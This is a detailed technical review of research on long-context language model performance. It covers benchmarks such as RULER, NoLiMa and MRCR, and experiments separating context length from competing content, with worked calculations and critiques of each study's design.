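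RULER also averages over the position of the evidence, so its score doesn't show how accuracy varies with position. *Needle Threading* (2024) maps a model's accuracy by length and depth, draws a line around the region where accuracy reaches the chosen standard, and takes the shortest length on that line as the effective length. A length therefore counts only if the model can find the needle at every depth. By this measure too, most models had effective lengths far below their stated limits.

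Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge RULER's main weakness, that they couldn't check whether its tasks predict performance on real work. They recommend it as a quick check of behavior and prefer more realistic tests where those exist. RULER seems better at ruling models out than at certifying them. If a model can't keep track of five variables in 64,000 tokens, it will probably also lose track of who approved what in a project's records, but success with the variables is much weaker evidence that it can keep track of the approvals.

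### Can an effective window be under 1,000 tokens?

Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, found far shorter effective context lengths than RULER did. A few leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens of context, and most had lost a lot of accuracy by 1,000. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were mostly newer than those in the original RULER study.

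Paulsen generated rows such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons" and asked four kinds of question about them:

- How many objects does one person have?
- How many objects of a certain color or type are there?
- How many objects are there in total?
- Who has objects of a certain color or type, and what string of digits results from listing those people alphabetically and joining their numbers?

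He defines the maximum effective context window as the largest number of tokens before performance falls measurably. This is a very strict standard. GPT-4's average on RULER fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 96.3% at 8,000, and with enough trials that drop would be measurable.

The type of question greatly affected the results. Models did best at looking up one person, which Paulsen tested with tens of thousands of tokens. For the other three types, he increased the context in steps of about 100 tokens and stopped below 4,000. The figures under 1,000 tokens come from these harder questions. The ranking of models also depended on the type of question. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up selected objects but among the worst at looking up one person.

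The models may have been able to read 1,000 tokens despite these results. In the total-count question, every new row adds another number to the sum. At about 10 tokens a row, a context of 1,000 tokens holds about 100 numbers. Suppose a model reads every row correctly but makes a mistake in 0.5% of its additions. It would get the total right only about 61% of the time with 100 numbers, and less than 1% of the time with 1,000 numbers. Its accuracy would collapse as the context grew even if it had no trouble with length.

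Paulsen argues that length is the cause, not the number of steps, because models did worse at adding up everything than at selecting some rows and adding those, even though selecting is an extra step. But the number of additions explains this result at least as well as length does, since selecting leaves fewer numbers to add. There were 9 colors and 15 types of object, so selecting by color leaves about 11 numbers out of 100, and selecting by type leaves about 7. With the same 0.5% error rate, the model would get a sum of 11 numbers right about 95% of the time.

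His figures are still valid effective lengths for the tasks he set, under his standard. They are a good reason not to ask a model to total a long list unaided. An agent that can run code would do better to copy the numbers into a short program, and its accuracy would then depend mostly on copying them correctly.

### Distances that training rarely covers

RULER shows that models lose accuracy well before the input fills their context window, but it doesn't show why. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that models get too little practice at connecting tokens that are far apart. Rotary encoding works by the distance between tokens, so the model has to learn how to use each distance, and long distances are rare in training even when the texts are long.

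A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighboring tokens, but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. In general, the number of times that distance *i* occurs in a collection of training texts *C* is

$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - i,\; 0)$$

where |*s*| is the length of text *s*. If every text filled a window of 2,048 tokens, only about 25% of pairs would be at least half a window apart, and about 6% at least three-quarters of a window apart. Real collections also contain many shorter texts, which have no long distances to offer. In SlimPajama, a widely used public collection, the two shares were below 20% and 5%.

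An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, one with a 2,000-token window and the other with a 4,000-token window. At regular intervals, they measured each model's effective length, the longest context in which it could find at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But each model reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after that distance between tokens had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. How often a distance occurred in training predicted performance better than the size of the training window did.

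Longer windows also expose a model to more text with real connections between distant passages, so this experiment can't show that the distances themselves are the problem. The researchers' second experiment gets closer, because it changes the distances without any further training. Their method, STRING, replaces the long distances that the model rarely met with shorter ones that it met often. In a nine-token text, the distances from the last token back to each token, starting with the first, are normally

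$$8,\ 7,\ 6,\ 5,\ 4,\ 3,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0$$

If the model has had little practice with 6, 7 and 8, STRING drops these and shifts the others along to fill the gap:

$$5,\ 4,\ 3,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0$$

The shift makes some distant tokens appear as close as the nearest ones. STRING therefore adds a small constant to the shifted distances, so that only tokens that really are nearby have the shortest distances.

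This raised scores on the four-number test by an average of 18 points across seven open models. On RULER and another long-context benchmark, it raised the scores of large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B by more than 10 points. These gains are strong evidence for part of the explanation, because the models themselves hadn't changed. They must already have been able to use some of the distant text, and unfamiliar distances had been interfering.

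It also fits where the failures occurred. In 13 open models, An and colleagues found that most failures involved needles in the first third of the context, which is farthest from a question at the end. Veseli and colleagues found the same weakness on early text when the window was nearly full.

Training on long distances can't be the only factor, though. Hsieh and colleagues found that a version of LWM trained with 1 million tokens of context did worse at 256,000 tokens than one trained with 512,000. They also found that Yi-34B lost less accuracy with length than Yi-6B, although both were trained on the same data at the same context length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the shortage of long distances in training as one of three causes, along with the limits of position encodings and of the attention computation.

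### Windows of 4 million tokens and more

If lack of practice is a large part of the problem, training on longer texts should help. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), from the company Subquadratic, reports that it did. The company took an existing open model and replaced its attention mechanism with one in which each token attends only to a small selection of others, chosen by their content, so that the computation for attention grows in proportion to length instead of with its square. It then trained the model further on about a trillion tokens of long books, documents and code, which improved retrieval from long contexts more than anything else the company tried. The model scored 100% on the needle test at 2 million tokens and 98% at 12 million, although most of its training was at 1 million. It scored 99.12% on RULER, but at only 128,000 tokens.

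Subquadratic's next model has a window of 4 million tokens and scored 92.6% on RULER's 13 tasks at that length, according to the company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), published on December 2. With the usual pass mark, its effective length on RULER equals its nominal length. GPT-4 had scored about the same with 32,000 tokens, so the length at which a model reached this score grew roughly 125-fold in under three years.

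Savant's average of 92.6% could include much lower scores on some tasks. If it were perfect at retrieval and tracing, its average on the other four tasks would be 76%. Savant also scored 68% on LongBench v2, which tests understanding and reasoning with inputs of 8,000 to 2 million tokens. It's unclear from that score alone how much of the shortfall comes from length, because some of the questions would be hard in a short context too.

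The startup Mirendil (2026) states that Fern 0.1, its model for coding agents, has a still larger window of up to 10 million tokens, enough for days of an agent's work. In the Chinese news report *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1*, Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) puts this at nearly 500,000 lines of code. Yang reported in October that Mirendil had used RULER as a basic check and would publish full long-context results later. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to the model as "coming soon".

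In 2024, before either company's announcement, the startup Magic described a model with a window of 100 million tokens in *100M Token Context Windows*. The model had to follow chains of up to six links between random strings, a task much like RULER's variable tracking. It scored 100% up to 32 million tokens and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. But Magic had trained the model on random strings, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle ordinary documents.

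The 200 engineers write about 267,000 tokens a day, so a window of 4 million tokens would hold 15 days of their work and one of 10 million would hold 37. A single agent could then follow a short project from start to finish without a handoff. A year of 250 working days would produce about 67 million tokens, so on a longer project the agent would still have to leave out or summarize some of the work.

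## Experiments that separate length from competing content

Making a context longer gives the model more tokens to read and usually more text that resembles what it is looking for. In RULER's hardest needle tasks, for example, a longer context also contains more wrong numbers. Either change could lower the score. If length is the cause, an agent should keep its contexts short and accept more handoffs. If competing content is the cause, the agent can keep a long record, provided that something removes duplicate reports and superseded orders.

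### Evidence worded differently from the question

In an ordinary needle test, the question shares words with the needle, the sentence hidden in a long text. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this overlap in *NOLIMA*. They hid sentences such as "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and asked which character had been to Dresden, so the model had to connect the opera house with the city. They also filtered the surrounding text to remove passages that might mislead the model.

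GPT-4o scored 99.3% in contexts under 1,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of what they had scored in short contexts. If effective length is the longest context at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-context score, GPT-4o's was 8,000 tokens. The lack of matching words between the question and the needle seems to account for most of the decline. In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, a model scored 98.5% when the question matched the needle's wording, 56.2% when it had to make one connection, and 25.9% when it had to make two, such as from the opera house to Dresden and from Dresden to the state of Saxony.

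Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of these question-needle pairs also require outside knowledge, so the test mixes two difficulties. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions. Every needle answered its question directly, but some were much closer to the question's wording than others. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight context lengths. The models generally did well with all the needles in short contexts, but as the context grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles less like the question.

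Chroma attributes this decline to length, because the question and the needle (the fact it asked for) stayed the same while the context grew. But the needles were about the main subject of the surrounding text. One needle was a piece of writing advice placed among essays that often discuss writing, so a longer context also contained more writing advice. Chroma checked that nothing else in the essays answered the question, but a passage that doesn't answer it can still draw the model's attention.

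In another test, Chroma added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't quite answer the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors included the best advice from a professor and the worst advice from a classmate. One distractor reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the drop tended to grow as the context got longer. When Claude models failed, they often declined to answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. A plant manager who could follow up on a missing answer may never notice a wrong one.

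Chroma also found that all 18 models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffling doesn't change the length or the words, so the arrangement of the text matters too, though Chroma doesn't know why.

### Hiding the added tokens

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove competing content altogether. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between them. They first used essays as filler and checked whether models could still find the evidence. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the essays. The model recited the evidence and solved the problems in separate runs, so the results show that it could find the evidence, but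 not that it did so while solving the problems.

They then hid the filler. The program blocked all attention to the added tokens but left the other tokens' position numbers as they were. The model could use only the evidence and the question, exactly as in the short version, except that they now appeared to be up to 30,000 tokens apart. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | 30,000 hidden tokens |
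|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Hidden tokens can't take attention from other tokens, so competition cannot explain these losses. The most likely cause is the distance between the evidence and the question. An and colleagues had already found that models are trained on few long distances. Du and colleagues tested this explanation by putting 30,000 space characters before the evidence and keeping the evidence next to the question. Scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, which suggests that distance is not the only problem.

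Larger models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 3 in programming and 1 in multiple choice, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 in mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points in multiple choice, which left it at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Perhaps it often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

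Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new context that contains only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. A small part of the gain probably comes from the copying itself, which raised the score by 5.6 points even without filler. The model is handing off work to itself, which is unusually easy here because the evidence is a single block and the model already has the question.

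### Neutral, competing and hidden filler at the same length

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) challenged the conclusion that length alone harms performance, objecting that hiding tokens creates a long gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training. A fair test of length would leave harmless text visible and compare it with other text of the same length.

Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random place in the context and asked for the river's code. Each trial kept the evidence, its position and the total length fixed, and changed only the filler:

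- **Neutral filler** was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- **Competing filler** was more sentences about secret codes, each for one of 51 nouns. Some of them were about the river too and gave a different code, which makes them rival statements.
- **Hidden filler** was neutral text that the model could not attend to, as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

Liu measured how much each filler *c* reduced the probability that the model gave to the right code, compared with a context that had no filler:

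$$\Delta_c = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_c}$$

The unit of this loss is the nat. A loss of 1 nat means that the probability fell by a factor of about 2.7. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, at 32,000 tokens:

| Filler | Median loss | Probability of the right code divided by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.004 nats | 1.004 | 96% to 99% |
| Hidden | 1.20 nats | 3.3 | 48% to 54% |
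| Competing | 4.76 nats | 117 | 11% to 21% (from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Visible neutral text barely lowered the model's accuracy, while hiding the same text lowered it by 46 points. This is strong evidence that the hiding method itself does harm, at least in retrieval. Neutral text also had little effect on three of the four other models, though Liu tested them only up to about 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

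The rival statements caused nearly all of the accuracy loss from competing filler. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other sentence mentioned the river and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Sentences with the same wording about other nouns reduced accuracy only slightly.

There is a problem with this comparison, though. When two sentences give different codes for the river, nothing in Liu's design shows which is the right one. Even a perfect reader would have to guess. If it spread its guesses evenly over the right code and *r* rivals, its loss would be ln(*r* + 1) nats. That can be set against the losses that Liu measured for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens:

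| Rival statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss (nats) | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Loss from unavoidable guessing (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

Guessing accounts for about half of the loss. At 32,000 tokens, where the average context had about 50 rivals, it accounts for roughly 3.9 of the 4.76 nats. The model did worse than a perfect reader, but much of its failure came from a question with no single right answer. An organization's records usually give some way to choose, such as a date or a signature. Liu cites earlier work where the question did have a right answer, because the model had to report the latest of several values. Accuracy also fell toward zero as the updates accumulated.

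### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

Liu also identified the eight attention operations in each model that focused most on the evidence in a short context, then measured how much of their attention still went to the evidence after filler was added. Competing filler cut this share from 51–77% to 17–31%.

Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2% to 8%. The relationship had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 35%, after which its loss rose steeply.

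Those trials were a weak test of length's effect because they ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens. But attention still explained far more of the variance than length did in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens (32% versus 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B).

Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed with it, so the result is a correlation. A model might attend less to the right code because it has already settled on a rival's. The retrieval results also come from a single artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the experiment can't show whether similar sentences about other nouns become harmful at greater lengths.

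### How rivals dilute attention

The softmax formula shows why a few rivals could do more harm than thousands of neutral tokens. Suppose that the evidence is one token with score *s*, that *r* rival tokens have the same score, and that *n* neutral tokens have a score of 0. The evidence then receives this share of the attention:

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{(1+r)\,e^{s} + n}$$

With a score of 12, *e*¹² is about 162,755. Among 32,000 neutral tokens, the evidence keeps 162,755 / (162,755 + 32,000), or about 84% of the attention. Three rivals with the same score cut that to 162,755 / (4 × 162,755 + 32,000), or about 24%. Other lengths and scores give a fuller picture:

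| Evidence and rivals | 1,000 neutral tokens | 32,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 12, no rivals | 99% | 84% | 14% |
| Score 12, one rival | 50% | 46% | 12% |
| Score 12, three rivals | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| Score 9, no rivals | 89% | 20% | 0.8% |

Each rival here takes as much attention as about 163,000 neutral tokens, so when there are three of them, cutting the neutral text from 32,000 tokens to 1,000 hardly helps. Length still matters when the context is long enough or when the evidence matches the question poorly. Evidence with a score of 9 does well among 1,000 neutral tokens and badly among 32,000, the same pattern Modarressi and colleagues found when they removed the words shared by the question and the evidence. Length and content therefore aren't fully separate causes, because the match between question and evidence determines how long a context a model can handle.

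Real attention scores show similar gaps. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured them in Llama-3.1-8B, using the small set of attention operations that retrieve information. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the same subject. On average, a token in a related passage got about 340 times as much attention as one in repeated filler. If related passages make up a tenth of the filler and repeated sentences make up the rest, the related passages get about 97% of the attention that goes to the filler.

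This suggests that the first few related passages should do most of the harm, and they did. Gao and colleagues held the context length fixed at up to 128,000 tokens and varied the proportion of related passages. In one test, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss occurred when the proportion rose from zero to 10%. A larger model with 80 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

They also tried to improve accuracy by changing the attention directly. Dividing every attention score by 0.9 widens the gaps between scores, which should favor the right passage, but it made Llama's answers worse. This doesn't disprove the dilution account, because the change affects every attention operation in a model trained without it. But nobody in these studies has shown that repairing the attention restores accuracy.

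### Distractors when only one answer is right

Gao and colleagues' experiment avoids the ambiguity in Liu's, because they removed any related passage that contained the answer. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, did the same with much shorter contexts of about 1,500 tokens. They gave two small models one excerpt with the answer and 19 without it. In one version, the 19 were those that a search program ranked highest for the question. In the other, 15 of them came from far down the ranking. These are the percentages of answers that matched exactly:

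| Model | Right excerpt only | With 19 top-ranked excerpts | With 4 top-ranked and 15 low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Replacing most of the competing excerpts recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and less of Qwen's, where the gain could be chance. But four top-ranked excerpts remained, and according to Gao and colleagues' results, a few are enough to cause most of the loss, so this result doesn't show that the number of excerpts matters more than their content. A version with no top-ranked excerpts would have been more informative.

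One of Gao and colleagues' own results is harder to explain by dilution. They started with 131,000 tokens, of which 20% were related passages, and removed only the random passages. Accuracy rose about as much as when they started with 80% related passages and removed only the related ones. Removing related passages worked better only below about 47,000 tokens, where it brought their share close to zero. If random passages took little attention, removing them should have made little difference. Either random passages compete more than the repeated filler sentence does, or the amount of text matters in some other way.

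The effects seem smaller in newer models. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared distractors on the same topic as the source document with random documents of matching length. For GPT-5-mini, the distractors lowered scores slightly more than the random documents, which left scores close to normal. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) used a retrieval benchmark called BABILong to test GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Removing irrelevant text that made up three-quarters of the context significantly improved the smaller Claude models' scores and did not harm the others'. Removing the middle of the context regardless of relevance lowered scores sharply because it usually deleted the answer. An agent that shortens its record without knowing which parts matter can thus harm its performance far more than the irrelevant text did.

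### What remains of a length effect in reasoning

Liu's case against a pure length effect concerns retrieval and is weaker for reasoning. When Liu repeated the hidden-token test on multiple-choice questions, two models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, much as Du and colleagues had found. At about 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text hidden, so hiding the text again lowered the score more than adding it did. But visible spaces lowered the score to 36.0%. Long runs of spaces are evidently not neutral, which casts some doubt on the tests in which Du and colleagues used them. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on these questions at greater lengths.

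Larger models reason worse after irrelevant text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The plays contain nothing a model could mistake for part of the problem, and the problem came last, next to the answer.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | After Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | After Shakespeare |
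|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned for less time and got fewer problems right. The researchers found no sign that the plays confused the models. In Qwen3-32B, an older model, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was 12% shorter, and the reasoning after it, where a model checks its work, was 36% shorter. The researchers then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when there was no irrelevant text and in 46% of cases when there were 16,000 tokens of it.

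Less checking doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model to reason at normal length after irrelevant text, and its accuracy still fell by about 2 points. The effect also doesn't depend only on length. A few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems, though longer text shortened it by about half. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b dropped from 78.3% to 57.6%.

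In more varied tasks, longer contexts may typically lower scores only slightly. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analyzed four models on 6,550 questions, comparing fairly short contexts with fairly long ones within each task. Scores were about 1 to 2 points lower with the longer contexts, and the difference was larger when the evidence was spread out. This is a statistical association, so other differences between the questions could contribute.

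Removing the irrelevant text can recover some of the lost accuracy even after the model has reasoned with that text in its context. Rodionov and colleagues took Gemma's finished reasoning and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% without them, close to its normal 72.7%. An agent with a long record might therefore do better to check a difficult calculation in a fresh context, as long as it copies everything the calculation needs.

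## Tests that need many parts of a long input

Most of the experiments so far put one or two pieces of evidence in a long input. An agent doing an organization's work often has to use more of the input, for example to find every complaint about a product or to pick out the current version of a procedure from eight. Models have become much better at telling similar versions apart, and the best published scores are now close to perfect on inputs of up to a million tokens. Models do worse when they must combine evidence from all over the input, although much of that shortfall also appears with short inputs.

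### Returning one of eight similar passages

The usual test of whether a model can tell versions of a text apart is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The context is a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks a model for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. In the hardest common version, the user makes the same request eight times and gets eight different texts. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of them. Mai and Attia give this example of a final request in *HELM Long Context*: "Prepend aYooSG8CQg to the 2nd (1 indexed) poem about tapirs".

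The other poems about tapirs could be mistaken for the right one, like the rival codes in Liu's experiment. But here the request specifies which poem is right, so the answer is not ambiguous. The model must notice all the matching requests and keep track of their order. An engineer faces a similar problem with a folder of eight nearly identical procedures when only the sixth is in force.

In the public version of OpenAI's test, an answer without the random prefix scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the right passage:

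$$\text{score} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here *M* is the number of characters in matching stretches, and *T* is the total number of characters in the two texts. Two poems about tapirs will share some words, so a model gets partial credit for returning the wrong one. If a wrong poem typically earned 20%, a model that picked one of the eight at random would score about 30%, and a model that scored 73.8% would have returned the right poem about 67% of the time.

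Google and OpenAI each have their own second version of MRCR, and scores on the two aren't directly comparable. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists results on Google's version from November 2025. OpenAI published results on its version with GPT-6 Astra. All the scores below are for eight similar passages. In Google's version, the shorter inputs are 128,000 tokens and the longer ones are probably 1 million. In OpenAI's, the shorter inputs are 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and the longer ones are 512,000 to 1 million.

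| Model | Version | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Google's | 47.1% | Not supported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's | 58.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Google's | 61.6% | Not supported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google's | 77.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In late 2025, even the best of these models performed poorly at 128,000 tokens. If Google's scoring is similar to OpenAI's, the two Gemini models may have scored little better than chance on the longer inputs, although both had context windows of 1 million tokens.

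GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the longest inputs, far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.8%. OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so users who choose a lower level may get worse results. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* lists a score of 95.2% for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on OpenAI's own test with two similar passages and 128,000 tokens. A little over a year later, GPT-6 Astra got about the same score with eight passages and up to eight times as much text.

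Claude models also improved on the eight-passage test. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at 1 million tokens, and calls the test the most stringent one for long-context retrieval at the time. A few months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 47.1% with an eighth as much text. Differences between versions of the test could explain some of the gap, but the longer input should have made the newer model's task harder.

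None of these scores is for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which may score even higher. OpenAI's table leaves the MRCR entries for Claude and Gemini blank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists a window of 1 million tokens and an overall score of 53 for Google's new model. Only one of the ten tests in that score is about long contexts, so the score doesn't show whether Gemini 4 still has the weakness that Gemini 3 Pro showed.

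Independent tests have also tended to use inputs shorter than the models accept. Mai and Attia, at Stanford University, compared ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens on MRCR and four other tasks. They used 100 examples of each task and limited every input to 128,000 tokens so that it would fit all the models.

### Using everything in the input

A model can ignore nearly all of an MRCR conversation once it has found the right requests. But the OOLONG benchmark requires it to classify and count items across the whole input. A hypothetical item might contain 1,000 customer messages and ask how many are complaints. No single message contains the answer, so the model has to judge each one before it can count the complaints.

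As with Paulsen's sums, small errors add up even if length itself causes no trouble. Suppose a model counts the complaints in a set of messages, half of which are complaints, and classifies 99% of the messages correctly. Some mistakes cancel out, since missed complaints lower the count and false ones raise it, but the total is exactly right only about 91% of the time with 10 messages, 47% with 100 and 13% with 1,000. An organization may need the exact total, but a lower score on longer inputs isn't enough to show attention loss.

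A related experiment shows how hard such results can be to interpret. In *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026), Esmi, Shahbahrami and colleagues gave four models up to 20,000 social media posts, about 300,000 tokens, and asked them to list by number the posts that showed signs of depression. Half of the posts did, so giving every post the same label would have been 50% accurate. With all 20,000 posts, the models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%.

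GPT-5 wasn't guessing, though, since about 95% of the posts it listed were correct. With half the posts in each group, those two figures imply that it found at most about 630 of the 10,000 it should have listed. It may have failed to notice the rest, or it may have stopped writing. A complete answer would have been a list of 10,000 numbers, which is hard to produce however well the model has read the input. The study also has some odd details, including a stated window of 32,000 tokens for GPT-4, which could not have held all the posts. It is better evidence that models do this task badly than of why they do.

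GraphWalks gives a cleaner comparison between finding evidence and combining it. The context is a long list of links between points in a network. In one task, the model names the points that link directly to a given point, which it can do by finding the right lines. In the other, breadth-first search, it follows links outward for several steps, and what it finds at each step determines what it must look for next. Scores penalize both missing and wrong points.

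Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports results from Anthropic's system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Claude Fable 5:

| Task | Tokens | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following links | 256,000 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Following links | 1 million | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Finding direct links | 1 million | – | 97.5 |

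At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 was almost perfect at finding direct links but 18 points worse at following them. Mistakes that accumulate from step to step could explain much of this difference. If a model had a 97.5% chance of getting each step right, it would complete nine steps in a row only about 80% of the time. The real scores aren't such probabilities, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a model could need extremely reliable retrieval before it became good at combining what it retrieved.

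LOCA-bench, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests this problem in office work, where an agent handles spreadsheets, email and databases while the amount of context grows. As an invented example, suppose an agent has to find which employees haven't completed a safety course and email each of them. With 10 employees, it can read the whole training spreadsheet. With 5,000, it may need many calls to the database, and the results accumulate in its context along with its emails and any error messages.

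In a test like that, the agent partly determines its own context. A good agent might query the database only for employees with no completion date, then write a short program to send the emails. Another might print the entire table and work through it line by line. The score therefore reflects skill with tools as well as the ability to use a long input, and an agent could do well despite a short effective context length. The GPT-6 Astra announcement doesn't establish how much the newest models have improved on this kind of test or on OOLONG, because its long-context table includes only MRCR.

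### The 250-fold increase and what it measures

The best-known evidence for rapid progress comes from the research organization Epoch AI, which combined two long-context benchmarks to estimate the input length at which each model's accuracy was 80%. Among top models released between September 2024 and June 2025, this length rose more than 250-fold in nine months. The longest context windows had grown more slowly, about 30-fold a year since mid-2023.

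These are some of its estimates:

| Model | Released | Window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,855 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | March 2025 | 1 million | 122,505 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first preview | April 2025 | 1 million | 13,643 |
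| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 |

Stated context windows barely predicted these figures. Llama 4 Scout's window was ten times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its accuracy fell to 80% at a far shorter input length, even compared with the lowest estimate for Gemini.

The estimated length increased about 128-fold from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's larger figure probably comes from a trend line through several models. The individual estimates look very noisy. The experimental and first preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same date in their names, yet one estimate is nine times the other. Gemma 3 12B has a length of only 30 tokens, which is too short for any test of this type, so Epoch AI must have extrapolated at least some of the lengths.

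One reason for such large changes is that accuracy often falls slowly with length. Suppose that a model's accuracy at 1,000 tokens is *A*, in percent, and that it loses *s* points each time the input doubles. The length at which it reaches 80% is then

$$L_{80} = 1{,}000 \times 2^{(A-80)/s}$$

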